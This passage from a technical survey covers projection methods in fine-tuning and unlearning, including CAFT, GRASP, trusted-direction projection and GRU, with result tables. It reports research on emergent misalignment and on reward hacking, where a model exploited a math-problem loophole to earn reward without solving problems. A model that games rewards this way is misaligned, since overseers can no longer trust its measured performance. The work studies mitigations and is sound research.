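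That direction may also represent part of the task, in which case projection removes some of what the model should learn. Bad medical advice, a common test case, is especially difficult because the narrow task is itself harmful, so a direction that represents giving harmful advice is part of what the model is supposed to learn.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, describe a method known as CAFT:

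1. Find candidate directions in the model's activations. One way is to fine-tune a copy of the model normally and take the main directions in which its activations differ from the original's. Another is to use a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into more interpretable features.
2. Read the texts that activate each direction most strongly, and select directions that seem to represent unwanted concepts, such as crime or violence.
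3. Fine-tune the original model while removing those directions from its activations.
4. Run the finished model normally, with nothing removed.

If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the chosen directions, step 3 replaces an activation vector h with

h′ = h − VVᵀh

Later layers must then work without the concept. By the chain rule, the gradient that flows back through h also loses its component along V, so earlier layers get no signal through that point to express the concept more strongly.

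CAFT's developers later tested the two effects separately on two models. When they changed the activations but left the gradients unprojected, one model did almost as well as with CAFT, while the other was about as misaligned as after ordinary fine-tuning. On that second model, projecting only the gradients recovered most of CAFT's benefit. The developers do not know what determines which effect dominates.

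Where the activation change matters, it may work like preventative steering, which adds an unwanted trait's direction during training so that the weights do not need to learn it. Such changes can have side effects that capability tests miss. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found that steering against hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests by 39 to 85 percentage points in three models, while general knowledge barely changed. Steering against sycophancy raised that rate in one model, from 8.2% to 11.9%.

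In models fine-tuned on insecure code, CAFT reduced misalignment 18-fold for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6-fold for a Mistral model. The Qwen model trained with CAFT was also much less misaligned than one that was trained for less time and wrote insecure code at the same rate, so CAFT was not simply limiting how much the model learned.

In other experiments, CAFT clearly improved true performance. kh4dien and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice tasks in which every training example contained a misleading cue, such as a link between gender and profession, and reversed the cue in the test. After ordinary fine-tuning, some models had accuracy near 0%, and CAFT raised it to nearly 100% in some cases. CAFT failed on a task that mixed questions about pronouns with questions about subject-verb agreement, where the researchers had trouble isolating the relevant features.

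### GRASP

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that removing a concept from the activations is too aggressive, because the model may need it for the task. Their method, GRASP, aims to prevent new reliance on the concept while keeping what the model already knows. It needs no labels:

1. Fine-tune the model normally with LoRA.
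2. Take the SVD of the update to each weight matrix. Keep only the strongest output direction u and its matching input direction v.
3. Return to the original model and fine-tune again, replacing every gradient G with G′ = G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ.

GRASP uses full projection with one forbidden direction in each weight matrix, which holds uᵀWv at its original value. If that value is 0.5 and ordinary fine-tuning would raise it to 2, GRASP keeps it at 0.5, and the model can still use it. The Adam optimizer can reintroduce some movement along the forbidden direction, but in one test the average alignment between the update and that direction fell from 0.718 to 0.015.

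The theory behind GRASP makes three assumptions:

- Every training example pushes the unwanted factor in the same direction, though with varying strength.
- The task is complex, so its average gradient is spread roughly evenly over many directions. Call their number r.
- The unwanted push is much stronger than the task's average gradient, because the original model does not expect the factor and the task to occur together.

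Let m be the length of the task's average gradient and α the average strength of the unwanted push. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the match between uvᵀ and the true unwanted direction, where 1 is perfect, is at least

1 − 2m / (α√r)

minus a sampling error that shrinks as the dataset grows. If the unwanted push is twice as strong as the task gradient and r is 25, the match is at least 0.8 before sampling error.

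The same assumptions limit how much GRASP slows progress on the task. A gradient of length m spread evenly over r directions has a component of at most m/√r along any one of them. GRASP therefore removes at most 1/√r of the average task gradient's length, or 1/r of its first-order progress. With r = 25, these limits are 20% of the length and 4% of the progress.

The third assumption is the most fragile. If the task dominates the update, GRASP still removes the strongest direction, and with it the largest part of what the model learned about the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the directions before removing them. In their medical experiment, the top direction accounted for an average of 60% of each update's squared length. This shows that one direction dominates, but not what it represents.

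The insecure-code test of GRASP used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The task score is the share of code completions with a vulnerability, so a higher score means the model learned the narrow task better. The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 39.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, directions from activation differences | 0.5% | 84.8% |
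| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP kept 86% of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning after two epochs and 97% after three. The drawback here was mostly slower learning, which extra training nearly made up for.

With incoherent answers included, misalignment fell from 59.1% to 0.0%. The drop from 4.0%, which excludes them, is the better measure because most of the 59.1% were incoherent. GRASP's misalignment rate is only half a percentage point lower than CAFT's, or about four answers in 800.

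Misalignment may also remain when the measured rate is zero. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models can score 0% on standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles their training data. That work tested other interventions, such as mixing in good data, but testing GRASP with such prompts would also be useful.

Early stopping is an alternative that takes less compute. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of task performance. Betley and colleagues are more doubtful, because their models kept improving at the task after misalignment appeared. GRASP's published comparisons do not include early stopping.

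The medical experiment used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 7,049 conversations containing bad advice. The adherence score, from 0 to 5, measures how closely the model's medical answers match the subtly harmful style of the training data.

| Training | Misaligned answers on general questions | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 |
| Activation ablation during training | 1.3% | 2.85 |
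| Activation ablation only at inference | 0.3% | 1.18 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 |

GRASP cut misalignment about fivefold with no loss of adherence. Ablation during training removed less misalignment but gave higher adherence. Ablation at inference often made the model refuse to answer.

In a third experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on financial posts that leaned politically right. GRASP more than halved the resulting political drift on other topics. The quality of the model's financial advice was 0.99 out of 5 with GRASP and 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning. The original model had scored 1.69, so GRASP reduced the damage from the poor training data but did not eliminate it.

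### Trusted-direction projection

GRASP removes one suspect direction and keeps everything else. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces trusted-direction projection, which keeps only a few trusted directions. Safe LoRA does something similar with a finished update.

Reward hacking seems to change the direction of learning, which is the motivation for using projection against it. Deng and colleagues compared the main direction of the weight update at steps 20 and 80. The average similarity was about 0.8 in clean training and about 0.2 lower in a run that learned to hack. This does not show that the change causes hacking, since learning a new strategy would also change the update.

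The method first trains the model briefly on clean, supervised examples. It takes the SVD of the resulting weight change in each layer and keeps the K strongest output directions as the columns of U. During reinforcement learning, it replaces each gradient G with

G′ = UΛUᵀG

where Λ is a diagonal matrix that weights each direction by its share of the K singular values. The weights add up to 1, so a higher rank K does not simply allow more movement. If the two strongest singular values are 3 and 1, going from rank 1 to rank 2 opens a second direction but cuts the gradient along the first by a quarter.

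Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a loophole that let the model earn reward without solving them. Every run included a small KL penalty. Without projection, proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps. With rank-1 projection, it did not reach that level within 400 steps, while with ranks 5 and 10 it took about 200 steps.

They measured true reward by testing the models without the loophole. They also tested sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and gradient regularization, two methods that favour flatter regions of the loss. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) proposed gradient regularization in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

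| Method | Peak true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Projection preserved true performance, which collapsed under every alternative. The evidence that higher ranks learn more is weaker. With 1,498 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the differences between ranks could easily be noise. Rank had a clearer effect on when hacking began, with rank 1 delaying it at least twice as long as higher ranks.

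The table may also end too early to show how ranks 5 and 10 fail. If the reported batch size counts individual answers, two epochs end at about step 190, just before those runs stop resisting. Deng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

### Costs, gains and the choice of direction

Projection improved true performance most clearly when the unwanted behaviour was a substitute for the task. Training puts little pressure on a model to solve the problem if it can exploit a loophole, or to learn the grammar if it can rely on a misleading cue. Blocking the shortcut leaves the intended solution as the main way to improve. In emergent misalignment, the model can instead learn the narrow task and the broad behaviour together, so blocking one is more likely to hinder the other.

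*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the largest apparent side effect. Nadaf compared Qwen2.5-14B's activations when it read the same answers as coming from a reckless speaker and from a cautious one, then removed the resulting directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice. This cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. But adherence to the narrow task also fell, from 0.902 to zero. Adherence and misalignment were both computed from the same alignment score, so making every answer safer would lower both. The result shows that the model stopped giving harmful advice, but not that it lost any general ability.

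Projection interfered less with learning the task when the task was writing insecure code, which is easier to separate from the harmful behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, removed a single misalignment direction from the activations of Qwen2.5-32B during training. Misalignment was 2.0% and the rate of insecure code was 8.0%, compared with 5.1% and 10.4% when they removed a random direction.

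A direction that works in activations may be useless for projecting gradients. When Nadaf removed his directions from the weight gradients instead, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without projection. Those directions accounted for only 0.3% of the weight change in a misaligned model. GRASP takes its directions from the weight change, which may explain why its gradient projection worked. In GRASP's insecure-code experiment, however, the labelled direction came from activations, as Nadaf's did, and misalignment returned in the second epoch.

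A constraint that covers too few directions can fail under longer training. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalized increases in 20 features linked to misalignment. This reduced misalignment by 93% and task performance by about 4%, but the misalignment gradually returned over further epochs. Their tests suggest that the model had learned to use other features in the same layer.

Even with a relevant direction, the type of intervention matters. When Drake and Eberstadt trained a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the misalignment direction, misalignment rose from 24% to 50%. Random directions did not have this effect. They suggest that training compensated by moving the model further towards the misalignment direction. This result does not show that projection would backfire, because steering subtracts a fixed amount, whereas projection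 removes only the component that is present.

Conversely, success does not prove that a direction is the right one. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an easy test in which researchers used a direction to decide which weights should absorb reward hacking. A direction contrasting vampires with werewolves eliminated hacking, just as a relevant one did, while a random direction left a hacking rate of 9.4%. Trusted-direction projection needs a similar control, because its published comparisons do not include a random or irrelevant subspace of the same rank. Some of the delay in hacking may therefore come from restricting learning to a few directions, whatever they represent.

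## Unlearning projected away from retained knowledge

A developer may need to remove private data, copyrighted text or hazardous knowledge from a trained model. Retraining without that data would be the cleanest solution, but it usually costs too much for a large model. Unlearning instead adjusts the existing weights. Using projection to protect retained knowledge during unlearning risks incomplete forgetting.

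### Why forgetting spreads

Gradient ascent lowers the probability that the model assigns to the forget data. It speeds up as it succeeds, whereas ordinary training slows down because the prediction errors shrink. If the model assigns probability p to the correct token, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score has size 1 − p, which grows from near 0 towards 1 as the model forgets. The loss also has no upper limit, so training has no natural stopping point.

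Unlearning changes weights that also support other knowledge. In *GRU*'s experiments, gradient ascent lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, from 63.7% to 24.7% on the biology questions in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Its accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 58.1% to 24.7%. Each question on both tests has four possible answers, so the model did no better than guessing on either.

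Negative preference optimization (NPO) limits the damage by multiplying each example's ascent gradient by

2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ)

where r is the example's current probability divided by its original probability, and β is a positive constant. This factor starts at 1 and approaches 0 as the model forgets. Many methods also add the ordinary training loss on the retain set.

How much forgetting conflicts with retention depends on what the model must forget. Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, found that the gradients of the forget and retain losses pointed in similar directions in every setting they measured, so raising the forget loss tends to raise the retain loss too. The conflict was weak when a model had to forget a whole class of images. It was strong when the model had to forget a random tenth of the training images, which closely resemble the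 ones it should keep, or a few fictional authors out of many.

Unlearning and retain gradients can conflict more strongly than the gradients in safety fine-tuning. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine of −0.40 between them while a model was forgetting cybersecurity knowledge. At that angle, projection removes 16% of the first-order progress on forgetting. At the strongest conflict in SafeGrad's measurements, projection would have removed only 2.6% of first-order progress.

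### Four levels of protection

The main methods differ in how finely they describe retained knowledge and in whether they keep aligned components.

| Method | Protected information | Constraint on each update |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | Running average of retain gradients | Must not oppose the average |
| Module-wise projection | Retain gradient in each part of the network | Must not oppose it in any part |
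| OrthoGrad | Gradient of every example in a retain batch | Must be perpendicular to all of them |
| Projected-gradient unlearning | Main input directions of each layer on retained data | Must avoid all of these directions |

### GRU: one averaged constraint

GRU projects the whole unlearning gradient, but only when it conflicts with the retain gradient. Retain gradients from small batches are noisy, so GRU averages recent ones, although the older ones were computed at weights that have since changed. GRU also limits the size of each update.

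*GRU* includes tests on TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. Forget quality is the logarithm of a statistical score that compares the model's responses with those of a model never trained on the authors to be forgotten, and 0 is a perfect match. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B after unlearning 10% of the authors. Before unlearning, the model had forget quality of −48.6 and retained utility of 0.63.

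| Unlearning loss | Forget quality: plain / GRU | Retained utility: plain / GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −14.4 / −12.2 | 0.00 / 0.31 |
| Gradient ascent plus retain loss | −13.9 / −11.8 | 0.39 / 0.54 |
| NPO | −8.7 / −2.5 | 0.29 / 0.46 |
| NPO plus retain loss | −12.6 / −2.9 | 0.48 / 0.50 |

Removing part of the forgetting gradient improved forget quality, but some of the improvement may come from preventing damage to the model rather than from removing more knowledge. Forget quality penalizes any difference from the retrained model, including the nonsense that a badly damaged model produces.

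A fairer comparison holds retained utility constant. To do this, GRU's developers averaged the weights after unlearning with the original weights until the model had a chosen share of its original utility. The next table shows forget quality for Phi-1.5, a smaller model, after unlearning 5% of the authors. Its forget quality before unlearning was −28.8.

| Utility kept | Gradient ascent: plain / GRU | NPO: plain / GRU |
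|---|---|---|
| 85% | −22.0 / −8.6 | −15.7 / −9.5 |
| 90% | −28.1 / −15.2 | −20.1 / −12.9 |
| 95% | −28.1 / −18.8 | −25.0 / −14.0 |

GRU did better at every level, which is good evidence that projection improves the trade-off. But the trade-off remains, because forget quality was still far from 0 when 95% of the utility was kept.

A method can easily preserve utility by unlearning too little, as the limit on update length shows. When gradient ascent was used to make Llama-2 forget 5% of the authors, the tightest limit kept utility at 0.63, but forget quality was −29.7, barely better than the original −32.1. With a loose limit, utility was 0.51 and forget quality was −3.0. Limiting update length without projection did not prevent the collapse in utility.

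On WMDP, GRU raised Zephyr's MMLU accuracy from 30.3% to 37.0% with NPO, and from 47.2% to 50.3% with NPO plus a retain loss. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell by about a point and 0.7 points, respectively. Accuracy on cybersecurity questions stayed the same in one case and rose by 0.3 points in the other. GRU therefore left the removal of hazardous knowledge about as strong as it was without it, but MMLU accuracy was still well below the original model's 58.1%.

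### Module-wise projection

The retain and unlearning gradients can agree across the whole network but conflict in one module, such as a weight matrix in one layer. Suppose two modules have one weight each, the retain gradient is (2, 1), and the unlearning gradient is (1, −1). Their inner product is +1, so GRU would leave the update unchanged. Module-wise projection changes it to (1, 0) because the gradients conflict in the second module.

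Module-wise projection is stricter than projecting the whole gradient, because an update that doesn't oppose the retain gradient in any module cannot oppose it overall. For the same pair of gradients, module-wise projection therefore allows at most as much first-order forgetting progress as whole-gradient projection.

Xiao and colleagues add the retain gradient to the projected unlearning gradient. They also propose SAGO, which uses only the retain gradient for weights where the retain and unlearning gradients have opposite signs, and only the unlearning gradient where the signs agree. In the example, SAGO's update would be (1, 1).

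They tested both rules on Zephyr-7B with WMDP, and on Llama-3-8B with RWKU, which asks about real famous people. For WMDP, the forget score is accuracy on hazardous questions and the retain score is MMLU accuracy. For RWKU, the forget score measures word overlap with correct answers about the 50 people to forget, and the retain score measures the same overlap on related topics to keep. All the methods below include a retain loss, and the plain version adds the forget and retain gradients.

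| Test and unlearning loss | Forget score: plain / module-wise / SAGO | Retain score: plain / module-wise / SAGO |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, gradient ascent | 24.7 / 24.5 / 26.0 | 25.1 / 53.0 / 54.1 |
| Biology, NPO | 30.5 / 32.9 / 30.0 | 38.2 / 55.4 / 56.0 |
| Cybersecurity, gradient ascent | 24.7 / 27.0 / 26.2 | 55.6 / 58.5 / 59.7 |
| Cybersecurity, NPO | 31.8 / 30.8 / 29.6 | 46.8 / 57.5 / 58.5 |
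| Famous people, NPO | 8.9 / 3.0 / 5.4 | 13.1 / 28.4 / 41.7 |
| Famous people, SimNPO | 9.0 / 13.3 / 12.9 | 44.9 / 53.5 / 56.9 |

SimNPO is a variant of NPO that does not use the original model as a reference. Before unlearning, the two WMDP forget scores were 64.4 and 44.4, and MMLU accuracy was 59.8%. On RWKU, the original model scored 83.2 on the people to forget and 85.1 on related topics.

Projection preserved much more general knowledge in every case. Module-wise projection weakened forgetting in four of the nine combinations of test and loss, by up to 4.3 points. These differences are hard to interpret because Xiao and colleagues first tuned each method to give similar forget scores, so the experiment mainly compares retention at roughly equal forgetting.

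Projecting each module's gradient separately also helped slightly. With gradient ascent on the biology task, this gave 53.0% on MMLU, compared with 51.0% for projecting the whole gradient at once, and the forget scores were almost equal.

In the cybersecurity runs, much less of each step went towards forgetting with module-wise projection or SAGO than with plain addition. The average cosine between the final update and the unlearning gradient was 0.50 with plain addition, 0.29 with module-wise projection and 0.17 with SAGO. The final forget scores differed by only about 2 points, but accuracy cannot fall much below the guessing rate of 25%, so this test may not detect the lost signal.

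SAGO's update does not always align more closely with the retain gradient than PCGrad's does when the retain and unlearning gradients have equal weight, although Xiao and colleagues argue that it does. If the retain gradient is (1, 0.1) and the unlearning gradient is (0.1, 1), their signs agree in every coordinate, so SAGO uses only the unlearning gradient. Its cosine with the retain gradient is 0.20, compared with 0.77 for PCGrad, which adds the two gradients. In the measured runs, SAGO did align better, at 0.57 against 0.52 for PCGrad.

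### OrthoGrad: every retained example

Averaging gradients can also hide conflicts between individual examples, as it did between old tasks in A-GEM. Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues designed OrthoGrad, described in *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025), for developers who need to get as much information as possible from a small retain set. At each step, OrthoGrad computes a separate gradient for every example in a retain batch, then uses full projection to remove the unlearning gradient's component in the subspace those gradients span.

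The complete method then adds some of the average retain gradient and trains only a LoRA update. In one experiment, Shamsian and colleagues made Whisper-Tiny, a speech-recognition model, forget one speaker. The table shows word error rates averaged over five choices of speaker. The rate should be high for the forgotten speaker and low on the general test set.

| Method | Forgotten speaker, new recordings | General test set |
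|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.1% | 11.1% |
| Gradients added without projection (NegGrad+) | 94.9% | 85.9% |
| Projection against the average retain gradient | 64.3% | 29.4% |
| Projection against each example's gradient | 96.4% | 26.9% |
| The same, with LoRA | 81.2% | 16.4% |
| Complete OrthoGrad | 98.5% | 14.0% |

The stricter projection produced better forgetting and slightly better retention. It was also more consistent across speakers, with a standard deviation in the general error rate of 0.6 points, compared with 14.1 when projecting against the average.

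Strict projection may have drawbacks that this result doesn't show. Training stopped once the error rate on the forget set passed 75%, so a weaker forgetting gradient would mostly lengthen training, which the table does not measure. LoRA also accounts for a large part of the improvement on the general test set.

Image classification gave a similar result. Shamsian and colleagues made a vision transformer forget 5,000 random ImageNet images, with 10,000 other images as the retain set. They aimed to lower accuracy on the forgotten images from 94.3% to about 81.1%, the model's accuracy on images it had never seen. NegGrad+ reached 78.8% on the forgotten images, but its test accuracy fell to 72.2%. OrthoGrad reached 81.0% with a test accuracy of 78.2%, but took 2,657 seconds, compared with 2,112 for NegGrad+.

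Shamsian and colleagues acknowledge that little of the unlearning gradient would survive projection if it aligned closely with the retain gradients. In response, they show that the cosine between the average unlearning and retain gradients stayed away from zero during training. A nonzero cosine means that projection removes part of the unlearning gradient, but it doesn't establish that enough remains. The cosine also understates how much projection removes, because the individual retain gradients span a subspace that contains their average and usually many other directions.

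### Projected-gradient unlearning: retained features

*Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (Hoang, Rana and colleagues, 2023) introduces projected-gradient unlearning, which protects layer inputs using the same kind of subspace as GPM. After the original training, the method stores a summary of the sum of xxᵀ over all inputs x to each layer, so it does not need the retained data later. When a deletion request arrives, it subtracts the contribution of the forget data and protects the main directions of what remains.

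In one test, a convolutional network had to forget 500 CIFAR-10 images from one class. After unlearning, its error on those images was 9.92%, compared with 9.28% for a network retrained without them. Its test error was 9.86%, compared with 9.78% for the retrained network. Unlearning took 88 seconds, and retraining took 1,021 seconds.

These results suggest that a model can forget usefully even when its updates avoid the main retained directions. However, Hoang and colleagues use accuracy on separate validation images to decide when to stop, so the match in forget error is partly a result of the stopping rule. Their main comparisons also omit an unprojected version of the same method, so any loss caused by projection is unknown.

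They identify a case where full projection would be too strict. When some training labels are wrong, removing their influence should also help the model classify those images correctly. The required change overlaps strongly with what the model learns from correct data, so blocking it would hinder unlearning. They therefore relax the constraint in the last layer with TRGP, the method that lets a new task reuse protected directions. When 25,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images had swapped labels, unlearning raised test accuracy from 45.4% to 83.1%. Training on only the clean half gave 86.9%.

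If no summary of the retained data exists, a developer needs a substitute. In *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) slightly alter the forget images until the model assigns them to other classes, then protect the layer inputs the altered images produce. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 64.0% to 1.4%, while accuracy on the other classes rose from 83.8% to 85.5%. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to another part of the method, which chooses new labels for the forget images to help the remaining classes.

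### When the gradients are exactly opposed

*Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines the extreme case in which strict projection stops unlearning altogether. When the unlearning gradient points exactly opposite to the retain gradient, projection removes all of it.

*GRU* proves a convergence theorem under which training either reaches a local optimum of the unlearning loss or stops where the unlearning and retention gradients are exactly opposed. For the second case, it suggests drawing another batch of forget data. That helps if the opposition came from an unusual batch, but not if the gradients on the complete datasets are opposed. The theorem assumes that the unlearning loss has a lower bound, which excludes plain gradient ascent.

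Random batches are unlikely to produce exactly opposed gradients, but forgetting becomes very slow before that point. At a cosine of −0.99, only 2% of the first-order progress remains.

Zhou and colleagues let the retain loss rise by a small amount ε per unit of learning rate. Their update is

d = b + λa, with λ = max(0, (−a·b − ε) / ‖a‖²)

Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary conflict-only projection. With a positive ε, small conflicts pass unchanged, and larger ones leave some of the opposing component in place. When b = −ca and the conflict exceeds the tolerance, the update becomes

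d = −(ε / ‖a‖²) a

For example, let a = (1, 0), b = (−2, 0) and ε = 0.1. The table shows the first-order effects per unit of learning rate.

| Rule | Update | Forgetting progress | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | (−2, 0) | 4 | +2 |
| Strict projection | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Strict projection, with a added | (1, 0) | −2 | −1 |
| Tolerance of 0.1 | (−0.1, 0) | 0.2 | +0.1 |

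The tolerance lets the model resume forgetting, but the retain loss still rises by one unit for every two units of forgetting. The tolerance only controls how quickly both increase. If the gradients stayed the same for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the retain loss would rise by 0.1. Adding the retain gradient to a strictly projected update, as Xiao and colleagues do, would reverse some of the forgetting in this case.

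More generally, Zhou and colleagues show that the total rise in retain loss is at most a multiple of the sum of each step's tolerance times its learning rate. A developer can therefore set an approximate limit on lost utility. Their convergence results require the tolerances to have a bounded sum, so a persistent stall would also limit how much more the model could forget.

Computing both gradients separately takes a lot of compute, so the full method, EUPMU, estimates λ from changes in the retain loss. If that loss rises faster than ε allows, λ increases. Each step then needs only one backward pass through a weighted sum of the two losses.

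They compared several ways to make a ResNet-18 image classifier forget CIFAR-10 data. Forgetting accuracy is higher when the model has forgotten more.

| Method | Forgetting accuracy | Accuracy on retained data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 100% | 100% | 94.68% |
| Weighted sum | 98.44% | 96.88% | 90.97% |
| PCGrad | 98.71% | 98.64% | 92.65% |
| Projecting only the unlearning gradient | 99.53% | 99.25% | 93.70% |
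| EUPMU | 99.64% | 99.69% | 94.29% |

In this comparison, projection improved both forgetting and retention, and protecting only the retain objective worked better than PCGrad's symmetric rule. Only one weighted sum was tested, so a different weight might have narrowed the gap. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the tolerance from the effect of estimating λ gradually.

Another way to avoid a stall is to move towards weights where the objectives conflict less. Patel and Qiu (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, evaluate the forget loss after a trial step on the retain loss. To first order, this adds a term that favours agreement between the gradients, without deleting a gradient component. In a test of unlearning a random tenth of CIFAR-10 from ResNet-18, the method's results differed from those of retraining by an average of 0.89 percentage points across four measures,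 compared with 1.62 for the best competing method.

### Retain-neutral perturbations

Cai and colleagues apply projection at a different stage. In min-max unlearning, each step first temporarily changes the weights to raise the forget loss as much as possible. It then computes the retain gradient at the changed weights and uses it to update the original weights. The aim is to find weights that still work well on retained data after a change that promotes forgetting.

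The usual temporary change follows the gradient of the forget loss, so it also raises the retain loss when the two gradients point in similar directions. Part of the next retain step then repairs that damage. Cai and colleagues' method, ROSU, allows only temporary changes at right angles to the retain gradient.

Suppose the forget-loss gradient is (0.6, 0.8), the retain-loss gradient is (1, 0), and the parameter change has length 0.1. The usual change, (0.06, 0.08), raises the forget loss by about 0.1 and the retain loss by 0.06. ROSU uses (0, 0.1), which raises the forget loss by 0.08 and leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order. In general, ROSU multiplies the usual increase in forget loss by sin θ, where θ is the angle between the gradients. Projection alone would multiply it by sin²θ, but ROSU also lengthens the projected change to the full allowed distance.

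ROSU also adds a multiple of this change to the permanent update, so the same direction drives forgetting. When almost no perpendicular component remains, ROSU takes an ordinary training step on the retain set instead, and forgetting pauses. When the component is very small but still above that threshold, ROSU takes a full-length step along it, although its direction may be mostly noise.

Cai and colleagues report that ROSU came closest to retraining in accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, both when forgetting whole classes and when forgetting random examples. They describe it only as competitive on the language benchmarks TOFU and WMDP. ROSU helped most where the forget and retain gradients were most similar, where an unconstrained change should do the most damage to retained knowledge.

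### What remains after unlearning

A model can perform poorly on the forget set while its weights still contain the knowledge. Relearning tests check for this by training the model further and measuring how quickly the knowledge returns. Projection could plausibly leave more of this knowledge behind, since it blocks changes in the directions that retained and forgotten knowledge share. Neither *GRU* nor Xiao and colleagues report a relearning test, so their results don't show whether this happens in language models.

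The image studies provide some evidence from membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether an example was in the training data. Hoang and colleagues measured the attack's success on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Unlearning reduced it from 0.640 to 0.534, so a slight trace may have remained. SCRUB, which trains on the retained data without projection, gave a comparable result. This suggests that projection left no more behind than SCRUB did, though the attack was run only once.

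In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, every method, including the plain weighted sum, scored 100% on membership inference, so the test could not distinguish between them. Shamsian and colleagues note that a model can get a seemingly perfect score because unlearning has destroyed its general abilities. Any test for residual knowledge therefore needs to compare models with similar retained utility.

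## Why orthogonal updates can still damage the protected objective

Projection can slow learning on the objective whose gradient is projected and still fail to protect the other objective. Real training steps may be too large for the first-order guarantee to hold, and the optimizer can change the direction of the update after projection.

### Damage through curvature

Let H be the Hessian of the protected loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. If the weights move by Δ, the protected loss changes by approximately

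a·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

For a projected step Δ = −ηb′, the first term is zero because a·b′ = 0. That leaves

½η² b′ᵀHb′

which projection does nothing to limit.

For example, suppose the protected loss is ½w₁² + 5w₂² and the weights are (1, 0). The gradient is a = (1, 0), but the loss curves ten times as sharply along the second weight as along the first. If the other objective's gradient is (−0.6, 0.8), projection leaves (0, 0.8). The table shows how much one step raises the protected loss.

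| Learning rate | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0063 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.094 | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | 1.145 | 0.800 |

Projection prevents 95% of the damage at the smallest learning rate but only 30% at the largest.

The damage also builds up if the method never updates a. Ten identical steps at a learning rate of 0.1 move the second weight to −0.8 and raise the loss by 3.2, which is 100 times the rise from the first step. If the method instead recomputes a after the first step, the protected gradient becomes (1, −0.8), and projecting against it shrinks the other gradient to about (0.16, 0.20).

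In their paper on CORD, Yu and colleagues give a condition under which an update g is certain to lower the protected loss:

η < 2(a·g) / (L‖g‖²)

where L bounds the curvature. CORD's update includes a itself, so a·g is positive and some learning rate satisfies the condition. If the update is b′ alone, a·g is zero and no learning rate does.

Curvature matters most when the model is already well trained on the protected objective and the loss gradient is close to zero. Projecting out the output gradients, as OGD does, can then prevent second-order damage too. For a squared-error loss on perfectly fitted examples, the Hessian H is the sum of vvᵀ over the output gradients v, so a step perpendicular to all of them has no second-order effect on the loss for those examples.

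### A fourth-power law for lost safety

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses curvature to explain why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. It describes safety with the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly a small weight change in each direction alters the model's output probabilities. The paper assumes that the model starts with exactly the ideal distribution of safe responses, so a small weight change Δ reduces safety by about ½ΔᵀFΔ.

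Their argument needs three conditions:

- Safety is sensitive to only a few weight directions, along which F is large.
- The fine-tuning gradient g is almost perpendicular to those directions at the start.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the gradient towards those directions as the weights move.

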